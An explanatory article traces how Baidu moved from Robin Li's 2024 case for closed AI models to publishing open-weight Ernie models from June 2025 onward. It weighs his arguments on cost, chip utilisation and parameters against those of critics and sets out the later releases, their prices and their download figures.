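# Baidu's move from closed to open Ernie models

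## Why did Robin Li argue in 2024 that closed models would win?

Baidu is a Chinese technology company best known for its search engine, which dominates the market in China, where Google is not available (Wang and Yu, 2023, *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence*). The company also develops Ernie (Wenxin in Chinese), a family of AI models that write text, answer questions and, in some versions, work with images.

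Throughout 2024, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, argued that companies that kept their AI models closed would beat those that let anyone download them. In February 2025, weeks after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with downloadable models, Baidu announced that it would open its next generation of models, ThePrint reported. It published ten of them on 30 June 2025. Since then, Baidu has opened some Ernie models and kept others closed.

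### Open and closed models

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model becomes good at predicting the next piece of text. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. It takes specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which process text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

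An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders can use it only through an app or an API, which lets their own software send it requests, usually for a fee per token.

Baidu and most of the press call open-weight models "open source". The phrase comes from software, where it has the stricter meaning that programmers can read the source code, see why a program behaves as it does, and change it. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, a study of open and closed AI in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, as examples. Licences also differ. Meta wrote its own for Llama, while Mistral 7B uses Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution.

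### How Ernie earned money

Baidu released the chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of that year, Baidu claimed more than 100 million users, and by February 2024 it said Ernie was contributing to revenue, according to Fortune (2025).

Some of the money came from users who paid for a premium version of the chatbot. Baidu ended that fee in April 2025 after 17 months, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shifts Ernie AI Model To Open Source*. Companies and software developers also paid to use Ernie through the API. Baidu counted 85,000 customers in April 2024, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu's AI Tools Turn Everyone Into a Developer* (2024). Baidu also built Ernie into products that already made money, such as its advertising system and Wenku, a document service with paying subscribers.

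Ernie's direct income was small. Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2024), a transcript of Baidu's August 2024 earnings call, puts second-quarter AI cloud revenue at 5.1 billion yuan, with nearly 9% of it related to generative AI. That is about 460 million yuan, or under 2% of the 26.7 billion yuan in revenue from Baidu's core business. This is only a rough guide to what Ernie earned, because it leaves out gains in advertising and probably includes computing power that customers rented for other models.

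### Li's speeches in April, July and September

Li was already complaining in November 2023 that China had more than 200 large models, many of them hardly used (Sun, 2024, *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*). On 11 April 2024 he discussed open models in an internal speech. The Chinese outlet Kuai Technology reported on the speech, and tidb狂热爱好者 reposted its account on a software forum in machine translation (*Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*). According to that account, Baidu had debated intensely whether to open Ernie at its launch in 2023. It decided not to because it expected the market to have several open models anyway, so one more from Baidu would make little difference.

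Li then argued that closed models were better, partly because they have a business model. TechNode quotes him as saying that "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent". He said closed models also respond faster and cost less to run at the same level of ability. He added that the strongest models in both China and the United States were closed, and that the smaller models developers derive from them were better too.

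Robin Li dismissed open models as mostly small and untested at scale, according to Liu (2024) in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*. He also rejected the comparison with Linux and Android, the open-source operating systems, because users cannot see what happens inside a model's parameters. He said that although Meta invited contributions to Llama, it remained Meta's product.

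On 4 July Li made the case publicly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), titled with his Chinese name, gives the most detailed account. Li said that an open model is less capable than a closed one with the same number of parameters, so it needs more parameters to catch up, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. He added that a company that modifies an open model ends up with a standalone copy, so it misses later improvements to the original and cannot share computing power with other users. Li accepted that open models were useful in research and teaching.

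Li's fullest statement on running costs came in a question-and-answer session with Baidu employees. The Chinese news service Sina Technology obtained the text and published it on 11 September. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) is an English version. An employee asked whether open models would destroy the business of companies with closed ones by catching up. Li said closed models should be called commercial models, because many customers share the cost of developing them and the GPUs that run them. He put the utilisation of Ernie's chips (the share of their time or capacity that does useful work) at over 90%. Someone who installs an open model has to find enough work for the chips without other customers to share them. Li said Linux users had already paid for a computer, but people who download a model's weights still need computing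 power to run them.

These speeches contain four separate claims, and they need different evidence.

### Do closed models pay for chips and talent?

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights allows its rivals to sell access to the model. A company that keeps its model closed is the only seller. In September Li said such a company could hold 70% of the market if it always stayed six months ahead, while a competitor held 20% or even 10%.

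In 2024, however, being the only seller of Ernie did not let Baidu charge much for it. A closed model can earn a good margin only while customers have no cheap substitute, and that year they had many. In May Baidu made three of its smaller models free through the API. In July it cut the prices of its flagship models, Ernie 3.5 and Ernie 4.0, as Bloomberg reported in *Baidu Upgrades Ernie AI Model, Cuts Pricing Further* (2024) on 5 July, the day after Li's speech in Shanghai. By August several Chinese developers had cut their API prices by more than 90%, according to *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a note on the price war from the research firm Gartner.

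Baidu's older businesses, chiefly search advertising, must therefore have paid for most of its chips and engineers. Meta could also fund Llama from advertising, and it published the weights. Alibaba even thought openness helped sell its models, because the developers who tried them were "mainly the core engineers at our potential customers", a company representative told the South China Morning Post.

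The claim is stronger for a start-up that sells only its model. On the August call, Baidu's management predicted extremely fierce competition over the next two to three years that only companies able to make a profit would survive, according to Chinese notes published by Finet (2024).

### Can outsiders improve published weights?

Li was right that weights differ from source code. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the lines responsible, fix them and send the fix back for everyone to use. Nobody can do this with one weight among billions, because it is almost impossible to tell what a weight does from its value alone. Improving a model means training it further, which takes data and chips and usually produces a separate version.

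Open models therefore lack one of the advantages of open software, but closed models lack it too, since their users cannot see the weights. Most customers also care less about improving the model for everyone than about making it do their own work well. Open weights let them fine-tune it without the developer's involvement. Baidu offered something similar through ModelBuilder, a service on which customers could fine-tune Ernie Speed, one of its smaller models. Li's warning about standalone copies presumably applies there too, because a customer who has adapted one version has to repeat the work when a better one comes out.

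In Shanghai, Li also complained that people who download an open model get only parameters and still have to train it to follow instructions and behave safely. This is true of a base model, which has learned only from bulk data, but much less true of a post-trained model, which has already had that further training. Developers were already publishing both kinds. In August 2023, for example, Alibaba released Qwen-VL, a model for images and text, along with a version fine-tuned for conversation, according to Alizila's *Alibaba's Open-Source AI Journey*.

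### Do open models need more parameters?

An ordinary model uses all of its parameters to compute each token, so a model with 140 billion parameters needs about twice as much computation per token as one with 70 billion, and it answers more slowly on the same chips. If open models needed twice as many parameters as closed models to reach the same quality, they would cost roughly twice as much to run.

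Some models avoid part of this cost with a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. Their running cost depends mainly on the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, which are far fewer than the total. At Baidu's developer conference in April 2024, Li used the same name for a looser arrangement, in which small models answered simple questions about the weather and Ernie 4.0 handled complicated questions. Baidu said this cost 99% less than sending every question to Ernie 4.0.

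This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. Ernie 4.0 would have cost just as much to run if Baidu had published it in 2024. Li's claim was an observation about the models available at the time, when developers kept their best work closed and the open models were therefore weaker for their size.

There was some truth in this. Two Chinese executives who supported open models that year conceded that no open model matched OpenAI's GPT-4 overall. They were Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 (*Key Takeaways from Zhou Hongyi's Speech at the 27th Harvard China Forum*, published by 360 Tech Engineering), and Fu Sheng, head of the app developer Cheetah Mobile (TMTPost, *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax*, 2024).

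Li's own evidence was weaker. In Shanghai he said that Baidu's tool for writing online novels produced far more usable text after it moved from an open model to a small model and then to Ernie 4.0, Baidu's flagship. The example cannot show how open and closed models of equal size compare, because the open model was unnamed and Sina Technology reported no sizes for either it or Ernie 4.0. Li's description of open models as mostly small was also out of date by April, since Alibaba had released the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-72B the previous December.

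In September Li dismissed the benchmark scores on which new models seemed to be catching up. He said developers guess the test questions and prepare for them, so models with similar rankings can perform very differently in real use. The criticism is fair, but it left outsiders with little to check his claim against, because he preferred to judge Ernie by how well it served its users, which Baidu was best placed to observe.

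### Does a shared service keep its chips busier?

The claim about utilisation is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that a chip costs $2 an hour and can produce a million tokens an hour when fully busy. (Both figures are invented.) The chip costs the same whether or not it is working, so

cost per million tokens = $2 ÷ utilisation.

| Who runs the chip | Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
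|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving a closed model to many customers | 90% | 900,000 | $2.22 |
| Company running an open model for itself | 20% | 200,000 | $10.00 |
| Cloud company serving an open model to many customers | 90% | 900,000 | $2.22 |

The company that runs its own chip pays four and a half times as much per token as the large service does. If the closed model's price is $4 per million tokens, the company saves money by running its own chip only if the chip is busy more than half the time. That is difficult for a business whose staff all ask their questions during office hours. Li was right about this, and people who think of open models as free often overlook it.

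The last row shows the problem with his conclusion. Any cloud company can download an open model, install it once and sell access to thousands of customers, whose requests keep the same chips busy. Li's argument is a good reason for a small user to avoid running its own hardware, but not to prefer a closed model. If Li was also right that open models need more computation, and this one needed twice as much, the hosted open model would cost $4.44 per million tokens, which is more than the closed model but less than half the cost of the idle private chip.

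Baidu itself hosted open models. In June 2024 its development platform offered them alongside its own closed ones, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2024). Early the next year Baidu's cloud business sold access to DeepSeek's open models at what Dolphin Research's *Baidu (Minutes)* (2025) describes as the lowest price in the industry, and the business's growth rate rose from 28% to 42% in one quarter.

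Li supported his figure of 90% with the volume of Ernie's traffic, which the English text of the September speech wrongly gives as over 6 billion calls a day. The correct number is almost certainly 600 million, which Li gave on the August earnings call along with a trillion tokens a day. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu Conference Call* (2024), published by the same outlet on 22 August, also gives 600 million. Finet's Chinese notes of that call have 6亿, and a translator who reads 亿 (a hundred million) as a billion will be wrong by a factor of ten. Liu's *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (2024) contains a similar error, giving Ernie 500 million daily "users" in July. Chen's *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* (2024) correctly gives the figure as requests.

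Even the smaller number comes to almost 7,000 calls a second, up from 50 million a day in late 2023, according to *Ernie Chatbot Use Soared 12-Fold in First Half, Baidu's Robin Li Says* (Liu, 2024). With that much traffic, 90% utilisation is believable, although Li did not explain how Baidu measured it. However, some of the calls came from Baidu's own products. By August, 18% of its search result pages contained AI-generated text. Baidu would have had that traffic even if everyone else had been free to download Ernie.

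### What did Li's critics and open-model users reply?

At a forum at Harvard on 13 April, two days after Li's internal speech, Zhou Hongyi dismissed the idea that open models are inferior as "nonsense", Caixin reported. Zhou thought companies had little need for one model that is good at everything. They could train an open model on their own data for a single task and beat GPT-4 at that task. He said such a model could run on consumer-grade chips and cut the cost from hundreds of millions of yuan to a few hundred thousand or less. His example was a security model made by his own company, 360, so he had a commercial interest in promoting it.

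Zhou rejected only some of what Li had said. According to TMTPost's *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models* (2024), he argued in July that AI models should not become money-makers for a handful of companies, but he thought it reasonable for developers to charge by the token because inference is expensive.

Speaking at the same Shanghai conference as Li, Fu Sheng called paying for a closed model a "stupid tax". He thought closed models might be slightly better because of the money and people behind them. But he said companies were spending millions a year on models their employees could not use, when a free one was good enough for many tasks.

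Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, spoke there on 5 July, the day after Li. He repeated the company's commitment to open models and said that it now published its Qwen models in every size and for every type of data, according to Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024). He said that training large models was very expensive for independent developers and smaller companies. Alibaba also hoped that open models would bring customers to its cloud.

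Caixin also found people who had already chosen open models. Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, considered closed models too expensive and too risky for his work. He began with a Chinese open model and Nvidia chips in June 2023, and by the end of the year he had moved to Qwen-72B, which he found as accurate as the closed alternatives. Xue Dong, an associate professor at East China University of Science and Technology, led a team that built MindChat, a chatbot for psychological support. After considering the cost of closed models and what would happen to users' data, the team chose open models from Alibaba, the start-up Baichuan, and a group that included SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

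A cloud company can run an open model cheaply for a service like MindChat, but the conversations then pass through that company's servers. If the service wants to keep the conversations on its own machines for privacy, it has to accept the idle chips that Li described and pay more for each answer.

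## Why did Baidu decide in February 2025 to open Ernie?

In 2024 even some Chinese executives who favoured open models conceded that none of them matched GPT-4 overall. That soon changed with two releases from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. It published the weights of V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024 and followed in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's advanced models and cost less to run. Visits to DeepSeek's website rose more than twentyfold that month, to 278 million, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025).

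### Eight days in February

On 11 February, Li told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that the cost of large language models had fallen by more than 90% within a year, according to the summit's *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025). He still thought companies had to keep spending. "You just cannot stop investing," he said, as Lim (2025) reported in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*. He sounded very different on openness from the year before, saying that if a company opens its technology, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it", and the technology spreads much faster, The Standard reported.

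Two days later Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would become free on 1 April, crediting lower inference costs. On 14 February it said in a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, that it would launch the Ernie 4.5 series over the coming months and make it open-source from 30 June. RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025), a Reuters story, describes this as a major shift in strategy.

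Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. Lim (2025) reported in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* that Baidu's shares closed about 5.5% higher on the day it announced that its chatbot would be free. On Monday 17 February they fell 7%. Dao Insights reported that some commentators blamed the free chatbot, which they saw as an admission that DeepSeek had beaten Baidu. Others pointed to Li's absence from a meeting between President Xi Jinping and business leaders.

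Baidu published its annual results the next day, and on the earnings call Li explained the decision to open Ernie.

### Baidu's position

Baidu had lost its early lead in chatbots. In January 2025 Ernie Bot had 13 million monthly users, while DeepSeek had 33.7 million and ByteDance's Doubao had 78.6 million, according to figures The Standard took from Aicpb.com, a company that tracks AI products. Baidu claimed 430 million users in November 2024, but that number presumably includes everyone who had ever signed up. Li said on the call that Ernie's last major upgrade had been in October 2023, 16 months earlier.

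A possible deal with Apple was also in trouble. The Information reported that Apple had struggled to get Baidu's model to work on iPhones, and on 13 February Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Alibaba was working with Apple.

Baidu's older business, advertising, was shrinking too. Baidu (2025) reported that advertising brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the fourth quarter of 2024, 7% less than a year earlier. That was still 65% of the revenue from Baidu's core business. AI cloud revenue rose 26% to 7.1 billion yuan, according to Baidu's *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. These percentages imply that advertising revenue fell by roughly 1.3 billion yuan in a year while cloud revenue grew by about 1.5 billion, only just making up for the decline.

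Ernie's paid service was doing much better than its chatbot. In December 2024 Ernie handled 1.65 billion API calls a day, up from 50 million a year earlier, and calls from outside Baidu rose 178% in one quarter. Businesses used Ernie throughout that year even though Baidu kept its weights closed. Baidu was weaker among individual users and among developers worldwide, who focused more on Alibaba's Qwen and then on DeepSeek, Fortune reported.

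A free chatbot might win back individual users, but open weights would appeal mainly to developers.

### DeepSeek in Baidu's own products

Baidu was adopting DeepSeek's models while it prepared to compete with the company. On 13 February it announced that it had combined them with Ernie in its Apollo software for car cockpits, according to S&P Global's *Baidu enhances Apollo smart cockpit with DeepSeek integration* (2025). On 16 February it said it would add DeepSeek to its search engine, as Fan (2025) reported in *Baidu brings DeepSeek to its search engine*. Tencent announced the same day that it was testing DeepSeek's R1 in WeChat's search. Baidu's new search features would be free, and developers on its AgentBuilder platform could use DeepSeek to build AI agents, TechNode (2025) reported. By mid-March Baidu had added R1 to its search engine, according to Fortune.

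Search was Baidu's main business, and the company had spent the previous two years rebuilding it around Ernie. By the February call, 22% of its search result pages contained AI-generated content. Baidu's decision to add R1 suggests it thought its users wanted something Ernie did not yet give them, even if only the DeepSeek name.

Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, Baidu could run the model on its own servers without paying DeepSeek for each answer. R1 gained users, but Baidu kept the search traffic and any advertising revenue from it.

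### What Li said on the earnings call

When a Citigroup analyst asked about the reasons for the move, Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models "can greatly help adoption", because people try them out of curiosity. He expected Ernie 4.5 to be Baidu's best model so far and wanted to make it easier for customers to try. Similarly, he said making the chatbot free would let people compare Ernie with other free services on equal terms.

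DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that openness attracts users than Li suggested. R1 was open, but it was also very good and cheap, and the DeepSeek chatbot was free. Any of these could have attracted people. Doubao, whose model ByteDance kept closed, had more than twice as many monthly users as DeepSeek that January. Openness probably mattered more to developers, who could run R1 themselves or use it through almost any cloud company.

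Li's answer also did not solve a problem from 2023. Baidu had decided against opening Ernie then because it expected the market to have several open models anyway, and by 2025 there were many more. Developers might try the best open model out of curiosity, but they had less reason to try the fifth best, so the plan depended on how good Ernie 4.5 would be.

Li said the decision also reflected Baidu's "deep confidence in our technology leadership". He cited a decade of research spending, Baidu's work on everything from chips to applications, and the growth in API calls. That growth shows rising demand, but not that Baidu led in technology. Some of the API calls came from Baidu's own products, and Li had said earlier on the call that falling prices had increased use.

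The confidence explanation also conflicts with Li's argument five months earlier that a company with a steady lead could dominate the market with a closed model. By that reasoning, if Baidu was ahead, it had the most to lose by publishing its weights. Confidence may explain why Baidu was willing to let outsiders test Ernie, but Baidu could have allowed those tests through a free API.

Finally, Li said that foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Ernie), whether open or closed, become truly valuable only when they solve real problems at scale. This is a reason to care less about the choice between open and closed, and it doesn't favour opening Ernie. But it did allow Li to change Baidu's policy without saying he had been wrong in 2024.

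Another Baidu executive gave a clearer commercial reason later in the call. The executive said that customers who started using models through Baidu's API tended to then spend more on its other cloud services. *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer* (Li Dan, 2025) quotes Dou Shen, the head of the cloud business, as saying that generative AI revenue had nearly tripled in 2024. If open weights brought more developers to Ernie, some might become cloud customers. But the executive was describing people who were already paying Baidu, and a developer who downloads a model can run it on another company's cloud.

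### What happened to Li's 2024 claims?

Li had argued that closed models earn the money that pays for chips and talent, but he did not repeat this on the call. If cloud sales could provide that money instead, Baidu no longer had to be the only seller of Ernie. It could also afford to wait for those sales, because it ended 2024 with 139.1 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, more than six times its research and development spending for the year. That spending had fallen 9% to 22.1 billion yuan, mainly because Baidu spent less on staff. The figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show what happened to Ernie's team, but keeping Ernie closed had not led to a larger research budget overall.

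Li's claim that open models need more parameters to match closed ones depended on developers keeping their best models closed. It no longer held after the decision, because Li promised to open what he called Baidu's best models ever.

He did not withdraw his claim that outsiders cannot improve weights the way programmers improve Linux. On the call he said developers would try Ernie, recognise its value and use it more widely, but he did not say they would send improvements back to Baidu. Baidu later placed more emphasis on what developers could build for themselves. In *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu says it hopes published weights will spare developers the cost of large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from bulk data.

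The argument about keeping chips busy also still applied, and it fits well with an open model that Baidu hosts. Management said on the call that Baidu could run any model on its cloud platform reliably and at a competitive price, which would include an open Ernie. But Alibaba or any other cloud company could host Ernie too, just as Baidu hosted DeepSeek's models.

### The March launch and the April price cuts

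Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1, its first answer to R1, on 16 March. It made both models free in the chatbot immediately, about two weeks ahead of schedule. Ernie 4.5 could work with images and other media as well as text, and Baidu said it was better than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at generating text.

Both models were closed at first, so developers could use them only through Baidu, which had promised to release the weights of the 4.5 series at the end of June. Baidu was therefore the only seller of Ernie 4.5 for 15 weeks. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Baidu also planned to launch Ernie 5 in the second half of the year. If Baidu kept to both dates, it would release the 4.5 weights months, or perhaps weeks, before it began selling a newer model.

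On 25 April, at its developer conference in Wuhan, Baidu launched faster and cheaper versions called Ernie 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo. Baidu (2025) gave their prices in yuan and compared them, in percentages, with the prices of the older models and DeepSeek's, so the other prices in this table can be calculated.

| Model | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output, yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
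| Ernie 4.5 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Ernie X1 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Ernie X1 Turbo | 1.0 | 4.0 |

On these figures, Ernie 4.5 cost twice as much as V3, and Ernie 4.5 Turbo cost 60% less than V3. Jiang wrote in the South China Morning Post that Ernie 4.5 Turbo was about 40% cheaper than V3, apparently confusing 40% less with 40% of the price. X1 cost half as much as R1, and X1 Turbo cost a quarter as much as R1.

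Baidu made these cuts two months before it was due to publish any weights. Developers could already download DeepSeek's V3 or rent it from many cloud companies, so Baidu could not charge much more than those companies for a similar model, whether Ernie was open or closed. Because DeepSeek had made a closed Ernie less profitable, Baidu would give up less profit by opening it.

### How far did Li change his mind?

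Li had become more positive about releasing models openly, but not about DeepSeek. At the Wuhan conference he said demand for text-only models such as DeepSeek's was "shrinking", according to *DeepSeek demand shrinking* (Mukherjee, 2025), which cites the Financial Times. He also criticised DeepSeek as slow and expensive (Chang and Chen, 2025, *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model*).

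Li's complaint about speed and cost resembles his 2024 argument that open models are slower and more expensive to run. But his price comparison doesn't support that argument, because it compared the price of Baidu's hosted service with DeepSeek's. Companies set prices for many reasons besides the cost of running a model. His complaint about text also applied to any closed model that could not handle images. Li was criticising a competitor's products while he had new multimodal models to sell.

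At the conference, he gave more attention to applications. "Applications are where true power lies," he told the audience. Baidu also launched an "AI Open Initiative", which offered developers traffic from Baidu's search engine and ways to make money from their apps, but had nothing to do with model weights.

Li explained his position more fully in a November 2025 interview with TIME, which Campbell (2026) published as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*. Asked why open source was best, he first pointed to PaddlePaddle, Baidu's open-source software for building AI models. He said, much as he had in February, that an open model gets more attention and people are more willing to try it. But he did not think open source was "the key for value creation".

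He then questioned the term itself, saying that models like these are really "open weight" because outsiders get the weights but not the training data, so they "cannot really replicate" what the developer achieved. He had made a similar complaint in 2024, that users cannot see what happens inside a model's parameters. He was right that the weights are not enough to train the same model from scratch. That matters to researchers who want to know how the data shaped a model's behaviour, but most customers only want to run the model or fine-tune it.

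Publishing is also less risky for Baidu because the release leaves out the training data. A competitor can host the finished model or train it further, but it does not get the data Baidu could use to train its next model.

In 2024 Li had recommended closed models for almost everything except research and teaching. He now told TIME that the best model was whichever suited the application. It could be small and open or large, expensive and closed, as long as it created more value than it cost.

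## What has Baidu released since June 2025, and what has it kept closed?

Baidu published the ten Ernie 4.5 models on schedule on Hugging Face (a website where developers share AI models) and other platforms. It has since released both open and closed models, sometimes in the same month.

The table lists the main releases, along with two closed models that Baidu was already selling before the June release. VL (vision-language) marks models that accept images as well as text, and B stands for billion.

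| Model | Date | Total / active parameters | Access | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | April 2025 | — | Closed | — |
| Ernie X1 Turbo | April 2025 | — | Closed | — |
| Ernie 4.5 VL 424B | 30 June 2025 | 424B / 47B | Weights, base and post-trained | Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 4.5 300B | 30 June 2025 | 300B / 47B | Weights, base and post-trained | Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL 28B | 30 June 2025 | 28B / 3B | Weights, base and post-trained | Apache 2.0 |
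| Ernie 4.5 21B | 30 June 2025 | 21B / 3B | Weights, base and post-trained | Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 4.5 0.3B | 30 June 2025 | 0.3B / 0.3B | Weights, base and post-trained | Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 4.5 21B Thinking | September 2025 | 21B / 3B | Weights, post-trained | Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL 28B Thinking | November 2025 | 28B / 3B | Weights, post-trained | Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | 2,400B total | Closed | — |
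| Ernie 5.1 | May 2026 | — | Apparently closed | — |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | 280B / 14B | Weights, base | Baidu's own |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 (API), 24 November (weights) | 280B / 14B | API and weights, post-trained | Apache 2.0 |

### The June 2025 release

The ten models came in five sizes, each with a base and a post-trained version. All but the smallest size use a mixture of experts, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025).

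The largest models need a lot of hardware because the chips have to hold all of a model's parameters in memory, not just the active ones. Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT* (2025) gives instructions for running the 424B base model on 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company would need all 16 even if its staff asked only a few questions a day, which is the problem Li had described in 2024. The 28B model needs about 67 gigabytes, so it fits on one of these GPUs, according to vLLM's *Ernie (Baidu)*, a page from the developers of a popular program for running models.

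Baidu also published ERNIEKit, a set of tools for fine-tuning the models, and FastDeploy, which runs them. It trained the models with PaddlePaddle but also provided the weights in a format for PyTorch, which is more widely used.

### How the models combine text and images

The VL models have some parts that text and images share and some that handle only one of them. SGLang, another program for running models, comes with documentation that outlines this design, and Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 28B A3B PT* gives the numbers for the 28B model. It works in four steps:

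1. A separate network called a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its parts. For a video, it does this for selected frames and marks when each one appears.
2. An adapter compresses these lists and converts them into the form that the model uses for text, so that pieces of an image and pieces of text can sit in one sequence of tokens.
3. In each of the model's 28 layers, every token first takes in information from other tokens, a process called attention. Text and image tokens share the same parameters here, so a question about a dog can draw on the part of the picture that shows one.
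4. Each token then passes through a few of the layer's experts, the sub-networks in a mixture of experts. A text token goes to 6 of 64 text experts, and an image token goes to 6 of 64 image experts. Both kinds also go through two shared experts.

After the last layer, the model predicts the next piece of text.

The model has separate experts because training on images can make it worse at text. If image tokens never reach the text experts, they can't change what those experts have learned. The shared parts still let the model connect a picture with words about it.

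The 424B model also has 64 text experts and 64 image experts, and each token uses eight of them. Baidu's description lists no shared experts for this model, so it must combine text and images in other parts, such as attention. The text-only version has 300 billion parameters, so the parts that handle images probably account for most of the other 124 billion.

### Baidu's comparison with DeepSeek

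In its technical report on Ernie 4.5, Baidu compared the 300B base model with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Ernie scored higher on 22 of 28 benchmarks. It needs much less memory than V3 because it has less than half as many parameters, but it needs about a quarter more computation per token because it has 47 billion active parameters to V3's 37 billion.

Baidu ran this comparison itself. The comparison covers only base models, so it is a poor guide to which company had the better chatbot. By then DeepSeek had built R1 from V3's base model, and R1 had drawn far more attention than V3.

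### What Baidu held back in June

In February Li had promised to open what he called Baidu's best models. By 30 June its newest models were 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo. In March 2026, Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5* collection of open models on Hugging Face did not include either of these or the original X1.

Baidu had formally promised to open only the Ernie 4.5 series, and it opened most of that. The Turbo model may be a faster version of one of the published models, in which case Baidu did not hold back much. X1 is a clearer case of Baidu holding a model back, because DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, X1's rival. Baidu later opened two smaller reasoning models, labelled Thinking, but not X1.

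Baidu also kept its training data, so in the stricter sense of the term, the tools are open source but the models are not.

The release was still generous for an open-weight model, with a permissive licence. Baidu also published both the base and post-trained versions of each model, so researchers can study what post-training changed, and developers who dislike Baidu's changes can start from the base model.

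### Who downloaded Ernie 4.5?

Hugging Face counted about 125,000 downloads of models in the Ernie 4.5 collection over the 30 days to mid-March 2026. The post-trained VL 28B model (59,300), the 21B base model (32,900) and the post-trained 21B model (21,000) made up 90% of these. All versions of the 300B and 424B models together had fewer than 900.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. A cloud company can serve many customers from one download, while an automated test that downloads a small model every night adds 30 to the monthly count. The figures also leave out downloads from other sites, including ModelScope, which is popular in China. Even so, they suggest that most developers who tried Ernie 4.5 chose models they could run on one or two GPUs and had little interest in the large ones that came closest to Baidu's best models.

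PaddlePaddle doesn't seem to have gained much either. The ten original models had about 123,000 downloads in the PyTorch format and about 300 in the PaddlePaddle format, although some PaddlePaddle users may have downloaded the files from Baidu's own sites.

### Ernie 5.0 and 5.1

In November 2025 Baidu introduced one open model and one closed model, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Ernie 5 is huge and natively generates multiple media*. The open model, Ernie 4.5 VL 28B Thinking, could read text on a screen, analyse events across a video and use tools to zoom in on details in an image.

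Baidu kept its new flagship, Ernie 5.0, closed. Baidu said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as its largest open model. Ernie 5.0 can produce images, video and audio as well as text, while the open VL models produce only text.

In February, Baidu published the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how it built the model. Baidu trained it on text, images, video and audio together from the start. It also dropped the separate text and image experts of Ernie 4.5, so any token could go to any expert. Other developers can learn from these choices even though they cannot run the model themselves.

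The report also describes a training method that produces smaller models, with fewer layers or fewer experts, in the same run as the full model. Baidu could therefore have published a small version of Ernie 5.0 with fairly little extra work, but it does not seem to have done so.

Baidu then released Ernie 5.1 in May 2026 and apparently kept it closed too. In early December, vLLM listed four Baidu models that people could run on their own hardware, but not 5.0 or 5.1. This is only moderate evidence that the two are closed, because the list also omits the 300B and 424B models, which are open.

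For a year, people could use Baidu's newest general model only through Baidu, and the open models were all from the previous generation.

### Ernie 5.5 Flash Base

On 5 November 2026, Baidu published Ernie 5.5 Flash Base. It is about as large as the 300B model from 2025 but has 14 billion active parameters instead of 47 billion, so each token takes roughly a third as much computation.

Baidu also redesigned the model to use less memory on long documents. As a model processes a text, it stores data about earlier tokens in a cache, which can take up a lot of memory. In 37 of the model's 43 layers, every 128 tokens share one cache entry. For a text of a million tokens, each of these layers stores about 8,000 entries instead of a million, plus a short stretch of recent text in full. The other six layers keep an entry for every token, so the model can still find an exact detail from much earlier.

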